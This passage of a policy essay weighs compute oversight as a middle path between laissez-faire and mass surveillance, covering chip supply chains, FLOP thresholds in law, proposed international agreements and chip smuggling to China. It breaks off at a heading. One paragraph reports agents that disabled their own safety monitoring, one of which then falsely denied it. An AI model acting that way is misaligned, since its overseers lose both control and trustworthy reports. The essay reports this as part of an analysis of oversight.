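# Compute chokepoints as a middle path between laissez-faire and mass surveillance

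## What is compute oversight a middle path between?

Compute oversight means regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Its supporters want governments to monitor the few companies that make, house and rent out very large amounts of computing power, and to leave everyone else alone. They see this as a middle path between laissez-faire and mass surveillance. Some technologists would let companies build AI as fast as they can, with no special supervision. A government that feared what any one person might do with a powerful technology could instead try to watch its whole population.

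"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI system. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, a developer's computers pass data through the model and adjust the parameters repeatedly until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but the total across all answers is large. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

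Both kinds of work run on AI chips, specialised data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100, which are different from the chips in phones and home computers. Large training runs now use more than 10^25 FLOP. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip about 800 years, or 10,000 chips about a month. Developers keep buying more chips because performance on the training task improves predictably as compute grows. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

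### The argument for watching everybody

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

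The main example is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Governments also could not have confiscated all the glass and metal.

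The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

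Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Halting technological development would require invention to stop nearly everywhere. Changing people's motives helps little if one determined person can cause a catastrophe; Bostrom thinks that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Punishment does not deter people who accept being caught. If the ingredients are widely available, the state has to catch people while they are still preparing, which requires watching them closely.

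Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" illustrates how far surveillance could go. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious scenes to an officer, who can demand an explanation or send police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs check the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

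Bostrom does not recommend building such a system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not say whether the protection would justify the harms, which could include shielding despots from rebellion or letting an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life. One reply, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, disputes the premises and argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is probably right and lowers the risk, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people. One person in a million would be enough for the glass-and-metal bomb, and a single competent group would be enough for a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

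The weaker assumption in the case for universal surveillance is that the ingredients are everywhere. Where they are scarce, Bostrom favours much narrower controls. In biology, for instance, a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Compute oversight applies the same reasoning to AI. It treats AI chips as a scarce ingredient, like the enriched uranium in the story, rather than a common one like the glass. If dangerous AI needed only a laptop, the comparison would no longer hold and Bostrom's hard choice would return.

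### The argument for leaving AI alone

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is a representative statement of laissez-faire. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so he has a financial interest in the debate. The manifesto's economic argument comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge about what people need and what things cost is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that a central authority can never collect enough of it to plan well. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, while the rest goes to society.

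Andreessen also argues in the manifesto that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and wartime friendly fire, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths a suppressed AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". 404 Media highlighted the manifesto's list of enemy ideas, which includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the "Precautionary Principle". Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen had called in an earlier essay for businesses to be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could.

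Delay is a serious objection to any rule that would hold up a useful medical system. But the manifesto counts the deaths that delay would cause and gives no comparable weight to deaths that a dangerous system might cause. Markets discipline a seller after the product has failed. Heim and colleagues agree that penalties after the event suit many of the harms AI may do, particularly those from inappropriate use. But they think control in advance can be justified for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. The middle path therefore accepts much of the laissez-faire position.

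Hayek's argument is also stronger against some kinds of oversight than others. An official who decides which companies deserve chips needs much more of the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought planners lacked than an official who only counts the chips.

### Why compute?

The standard case for the middle position is Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues' summary of the paper calls suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy". The paper divides the inputs to AI into data, algorithms, compute and human talent, and argues that compute is the easiest to govern. Data and algorithms spread by copying. Governing talent would mean governing people, and the paper argues that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit how far a state may do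 that.

Rules on the use of finished models would not be enough, because one copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware and copies spread easily, whether the developer publishes the parameters (an open-weight model) or a thief steals them. To find every copy, an authority would have to look inside a great many computers, in far more places than those where the largest-scale training happens. That leads back towards the surveillance that compute oversight is supposed to avoid.

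On this account, four properties make compute governable. The first is that it is detectable, because it takes so much electricity and space. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a 20,000-chip H100 supercomputer that Amazon's cloud business had announced. Each server of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Current fleets are far bigger. OpenAI's compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or as much as roughly 1.5 million American homes. Facilities on this scale need permits and grid connections, and most show up on satellite images, although an operator could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre also does not show an inspector what its computers are doing. To learn that, the inspector would need the owner to monitor and report on how customers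 use them, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge raises privacy concerns.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, which can cut customers off. Nobody can cut off access to a published method, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Another advantage of chips is that two people cannot use the same capacity at the same moment, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm.

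Compute is also quantifiable. Chips have published specifications, so analysts can convert different models into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by comparing peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind of calculation common in AI. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance varies with the task, and the unit measures capacity rather than what anyone has built with it. From public information, Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind was using between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The company itself could give a much tighter figure. Because compute is countable, a law can set a compute threshold, an amount above which a duty such as reporting or testing begins.

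The last property is that few companies supply the hardware. A compute chokepoint is a stage in the supply chain where this is true, so that overseeing a handful of firms reaches nearly everyone who needs large amounts of compute.

### Along the supply chain

| Stage | Number of important firms | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | 1 | ASML |
| Fabrication and packaging of advanced AI chips | 1 dominant | TSMC |
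| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| AI chip design | 5 | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei |
| Ownership of large chip fleets, including the main clouds | 5 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Makers of the most advanced chips rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has developed commercial EUV machines. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, note that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers. Using ASML's history as a reference, they argue that forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines should start from the late 2030s. A Chinese start-up has shown a prototype 15-watt EUV light source with 90 per cent domestic components, but *China startup demoes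 prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) describes it as years from viability. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reached a similar conclusion in October. However, some analysts think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently.

The machines go to fabrication plants, whose most important operator is the Taiwanese company TSMC. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, the labels for two of the most advanced generations of chipmaking. The wider market is slightly less concentrated. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for televisions, and puts TSMC's share of revenue at 72.5 per cent, Samsung's at 5.9 per cent and that of China's SMIC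 at 5.4 per cent.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and advanced packaging to join the two. Inspectors may be able to track AI chips better by counting these parts than by counting wafers, because most of the advanced wafers go into other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips took only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. The same four designers take roughly 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging, and they bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025.

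Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that five designers account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia about 65.5 per cent of the compute that the five shipped in the last quarter of 2025, or 2.96 million H100-equivalents. Google shipped 976,000, and Huawei, the only Chinese company among the five, shipped 132,000. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia a share of over 90 per cent, but they counted only data-centre graphics processors, which leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design. Google and Amazon complicate any rule that relies on sellers to report their buyers, because both fill their own data centres with chips they designed themselves.

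Ownership is less concentrated at the last stage, where chips sit in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The other 29 per cent belongs to smaller clouds, AI developers, Chinese companies and others. A company that owns a large fleet does not necessarily use it to train frontier models. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, and Google and Meta use a good deal of theirs to choose which adverts and posts people see. Monitoring every large fleet would therefore cover a lot of computing unrelated to the dangers in question. The firms are also based in only a few countries, which gives some governments far more leverage than others.

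### Three questions for any measure

Oversight can be intrusive even if it covers only a few firms. Proposals range from counting exported machines to monitoring what a data centre's customers are doing, and three questions help to place each one between laissez-faire and mass surveillance.

1. How many parties does the overseer watch? A licence for EUV exports involves one manufacturer and its customers. Bostrom's freedom tag involves everyone alive.
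2. What does the overseer see? It may be identity (who is renting the chips), quantity (how many chips, for how long) or content (the data, the code and the conversations with the model).
3. What can the overseer stop? A register of chips stops nothing on its own. Sastry and colleagues also discuss sharing control over risky training runs among several parties, any of which might be able to block a run before it began.

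Knowing whom a rule monitors can mislead without knowing what it reveals. OpenAI is one company, but around a billion people use its products. Requiring it to report how many chips it uses would reveal nothing about those people. Giving inspectors access to its inference traffic would let them monitor those users, even if the rule formally applied only to OpenAI.

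## What would be overseen, and who would be watched?

The lightest rules now in force apply to a few developers, identified by a compute threshold, and mainly require them to provide documents about their own models. A company can estimate how many FLOP a training run will need before starting it, so it knows in advance whether the rules will apply. A start-up or university lab far below the threshold can ignore them.

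### Thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (partly by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers risky. The Commission can also demand access to a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

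California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't give the state power to block a model's release.

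From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Under President Biden's executive order, developers also had to report the results of their safety tests and the steps they took to protect the model's parameters. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed, had to report its location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, and federal oversight has since relied on voluntary arrangements. The White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the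 starting date.

None of these rules requires a developer to report who uses its model or what they type into it. Their main weakness is that they rely on developers to count their own compute. The American rule on clusters would have helped officials check those figures, because they could have questioned a company that owned 100,000 chips but reported no large training runs.

A threshold also measures size, which is only a rough guide to danger. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told California's policy working group that compute thresholds are "an excellent initial filter" for choosing which models a law should cover. It also recommended combining them with exemptions, tiered duties and tests of what a model can do (LawAI 2025).

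### Inspectors inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed heavier duties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks and submit the models to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block a training run it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would require a developer that has built a much stronger model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

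This oversight would cover roughly the same companies as the existing laws but examine them much more closely. Counting chips can't show whether a developer is using its newest model to develop the next one, so someone has to go into the company and check. Compute would still help a regulator decide which companies to inspect, but inspectors would mostly examine models and staff.

Users might also be watched, because an evaluator may want to read their conversations with a released model to find out how it behaves. A law of this kind would need to specify which of these conversations evaluators could see and whether they could pass anything on to the government.

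### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, have drafted a much stricter regime. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

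The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would have prevented developers from training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), two open-weight models that Scher and colleagues place near the 2025 frontier. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A group within the hardware limit could therefore do some training that requires approval without getting it, but it would struggle to do any that the agreement bans outright.

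This rule covers far more organisations than existing laws do. A hospital or university with three eight-chip servers would have to put them under monitoring. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips using supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the hardware in monitored facilities, so they could tell whether it was running old models or training new ones.

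Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. They argue that a cap on compute would fail by itself, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models with the same number of FLOP. The coalition would therefore prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would check on those people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Sastry and colleagues favoured regulating compute partly because it did not require regulating people, and this agreement would lose some of that advantage.

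### Plan A

*AI 2040* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a different agreement, called Plan A. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and AI then advances slowly and publicly, with superintelligence delayed until 2040. Training continues under a ceiling that both countries raise together.

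Scott Alexander (2026) summarises the rules on hardware in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories that make AI chips and companies that buy them would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres would also register, and would have to show that they could resist cyberattacks. Any data centre that trained models would have to record basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database, and be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed to run.

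The two governments would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in enormous data centres, and inspectors would find many of the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of the chips, according to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The chips would go to licensed sites that auditors from the other country could visit.

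Either country could halt the chips' work at any time. The plan is to eventually do this with cryptographic software on the chips, and to use cruder kill switches until that is ready. The AI Futures Project calls the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, because each country could shut down the other's data centres.

Usable monitoring equipment does not exist yet. In July 2026 Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on it, expected it to take one or two years. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, describes the tools as still not ready in December. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off.

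| Measure | Whom it covers | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023–25 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; owners of very large clusters | Training runs, test results, location and size of clusters | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | Test results and incidents; the model itself on request | The model's availability in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Safety plans, model reports, incidents | Nothing, though it can seek fines |
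| Amodei's proposals | Frontier developers | Models and work inside the company | Risky training runs |
| Scher and colleagues | Holders of more than 16 H100-equivalents; AI researchers | Location and use of chips, training methods, research | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unapproved training above 10^22, some research |
| Plan A | Chip factories, buyers and data centres | Location of chips, training records, what data centres are running | Resale, training, or whole data centres |

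### Is it surveillance?

Several critics called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, replies that the burden would fall on firms and that other people would notice little. Chip factories and data-centre operators would fill in more forms and admit more inspectors, much as makers of controlled medicines do. Alexander guesses that chip prices would rise by a few per cent, and that chipmaking would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory strictness.

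This reply is convincing for the registers and the public database. Mass surveillance means routinely collecting information about what identifiable individuals do, without specific grounds to suspect each of them. A list of chip factories, corporate buyers and training runs contains hardly any such information.

The reply is much weaker on inference. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) praises Plan A's openness about research but objects that governments would gain physical access to what people ask AI systems. It argues that the optical taps Plan A would use to check what data centres are running would make the traffic available to governments as plain text. If most of the economy comes to depend on AI, as Plan A predicts, that traffic would include business plans, engineering work and political strategy.

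Plan A includes a privacy rule. Some consumer services would run with "zero data retention", meaning the company stores neither the questions nor the answers. According to the essay, this guarantee would apply fully to at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a probabilistic version of it, and 100 billion with no guarantee. If operators used every category to its limit, about one-millionth of the hardware would be fully private. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone was already using at least ten times that fully private limit at the end of 2025.

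The essay also notes that Plan A has no way to make either government keep the privacy rule. Each country would have a strong motive to catch the other hiding chips, but much less reason to object if the other read its own citizens' conversations.

A Plan A co-author replied in a comment on the essay that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private inference. The co-author also argued that the alternatives would bring worse surveillance, but accepted that governments might start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. If the plan can work with less access, its designers have good reason to write the narrower version into the deal from the start.

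Engineers may be able to limit what inspectors read. A verification design published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, would use network taps to gather evidence detailed enough to identify each forward pass, a single run of data through a model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to keep the contents confidential. The data centre gives the inspector signed hashes, short codes that commit the data centre to a record without revealing its contents. The inspector can later have randomly chosen records checked in a secure environment that discloses only agreed facts. But the data centre has to keep the plain text in case an inspector asks for it. That conflicts with a promise to store nothing, and the company's own government might order the company to hand over the records.

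Alexander also argues that people already live with this kind of monitoring. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders had decided against it. The example shows that conversations with chatbots are less private than many users assume, but it is a poor argument for giving governments a direct connection to them.

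Plan A's reserve measures would reach ordinary buyers more directly. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of all today's phones and computers. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. But if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A suggests a cap-and-trade system, under which manufacturers would need tradable permits for a limited supply of chips. Manufacturers could also redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander says that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, though some buyers might pay a tax.

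Neither measure requires anyone to monitor what a buyer does, so neither is surveillance. But a redesigned chip would restrict what people could do with their own computers, which is far from leaving individuals alone. The measures may also be more likely than Alexander implies. He suggests that governments might be able to skip them if AI does not cause explosive economic growth, but he also calculates that consumer hardware will reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s at ordinary growth rates, several years before Plan A's delay ends.

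Some defenders accept that there is a threat to liberty but argue that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers, but reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), argues that the real disagreement is over whether superintelligence is coming soon. He does not endorse Plan A and thinks that someone who expects no superintelligence should reject it. Forecasts of superintelligence are a reasonable basis for deciding whether the intrusion is worth it, but they do not reduce it. Checks on researchers who are not suspected of anything are surveillance, even if they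 cover only 10,000 people. Access to everyone's inference traffic would be mass surveillance if governments used it routinely.

### What it would catch and what it would miss

Compute oversight is better suited to secret training runs than to any other danger, though existing laws are not well designed for detecting them. A developer that hid a run of 10^25 FLOP would break the AI Act, but the Act does not give the Commission a register of chips that might reveal it. The Commission would have to hear about the run from an employee, a supplier or a journalist.

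Plan A's inspectors would have a much better chance of finding hidden chips, but the 1.5 per cent of chips they missed could still matter. For every million H100-equivalents in the world, they would miss 15,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in less than three weeks. Plan A tolerates this because the legal projects would have far more compute. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a Plan A co-author estimated that even a well-prepared secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. The co-author gave such a project around a 10 per cent chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts, undetected and before 2040. That figure comes from the group's own model of AI progress, and nobody has yet been able to test it against a real agreement.

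A company can also obey every rule about chips and still lose control of a model, and an inspector who only counted its chips would not find out. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported on two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which AI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

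SB 53 comes closer, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, so a regulator may never hear about a case that the company considers minor. Evaluators inside the company could form their own view, though they might still depend on it for resources. METR, a non-profit evaluator, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for use, to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paid for the credits METR used. California has since passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

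Compute oversight can do little about a model that somebody has already stolen or published. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Together, those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek-R1 needs about 700. A group could therefore run the model within the rules, even though nobody would be allowed to train it again. Scher and colleagues write that if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also need to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models but would not search people's computers for old ones.

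Existing laws are difficult to use to police governments. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 applies to companies. The two international agreements do cover state programmes, and American and Chinese inspectors would have a strong incentive to search hard for each other's. It is less clear what would happen after they found one. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) argues that the mutual halt would deter the wrong country. If the United States broke the deal and pulled ahead, China could shut down American data centres, but it would lose its own as well, immediately harming its companies and citizens. The United States could meanwhile have copied its best models and algorithms to somewhere safe. China might well join the race instead. The Plan A comment that gave a secret project a 10 per cent chance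 of success also put the chance of the deal collapsing or seriously weakening in the same period at about 50 per cent.

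## How well have chip controls held so far?

The main real-world test of a compute chokepoint is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of AI chips above certain performance limits. It tightened the limits in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. The department lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports.

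Oversight aimed at dangerous AI would face a different problem from the export controls, which target a rival state with its own chip industry, plenty of money and no wish to cooperate. China doesn't ban the sale of restricted chips once they are in the country, so dealers advertise them online. Few groups that might build a dangerous AI could count on similar protection from a government.

In another way, the export controls are easier to make work than a rule meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. They only have to keep China behind the United States, which they can do even if many chips get through. The broader rule would fail as soon as one group had enough chips. The controls also cover only exports. An American company can buy as many H100s as it can pay for, so the controls have not tested whether a government can track chips at home.

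### How many chips got through?

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips to China "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That matches the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which is 466,000 chips (90 per cent range 211,000 to 1.09 million). Many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, so the total is equivalent to about 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million).

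Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the flow of chips at two points, when they left legitimate supply chains and when they went on sale in China.

The first estimate starts from a dozen cases in indictments and press investigations, in which about 282,000 H100-equivalents were allegedly diverted. Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China.

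The model then lowers the total for allegations that may be wrong and raises it for undetected smuggling. A rough calculation shows that the result depends heavily on the second adjustment. If three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that such reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which leaves about 150,000. The true total is then about 600,000 if investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, 190,000 if they detect 80 per cent, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 per cent.

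Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Its central value of 25 per cent is an informed guess based on the shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud that investigators are thought to catch, and chip smuggling may be very different from both.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This produced a higher figure, 700,000 H100-equivalents, and an even wider range. The published estimate combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the first.

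The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier model in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers, and in the other, real cloud companies in third countries buy in bulk and send part of the hardware on. CNAS also found 132 online listings in China that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but considered those data patchy and probably unreliable.

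Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to CNAS's, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may be an ordinary discrepancy between the two countries' customs records, but it makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

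### What have prosecutors proved?

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions at the start of December 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that a contractor in the Super Micro case pleaded guilty in October. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, according to Fortune (2026). The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth of servers reached China, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion headline figure, although prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

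The Houston company Hao Global and its owner have pleaded guilty to smuggling. The U.S. Department of Justice says they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, says 1,776 chips reached China.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
| Smuggled to China by then, Epoch AI's central estimate | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
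| Alleged in indictments and press investigations | about 282,000 |
| Reached China according to the Hao Global plea deal | 1,776 |

Courts move slowly, and prosecutors need to prove only enough for a conviction, so the last row is a poor guide to the real total. The larger numbers, though, rest on allegations and modelling.

Smuggling has also continued. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly entered China. The alleged central figure was a senior manager at Nvidia (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). The penalties may not deter many people. In June, a federal court in California sentenced one smuggler to a year and a day in prison (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about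 $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double the US government's annual budget for enforcing all its export controls.

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so smugglers took only about 3 per cent of the total. But those chips made up about a third of all the AI compute in China.

### What has China built instead?

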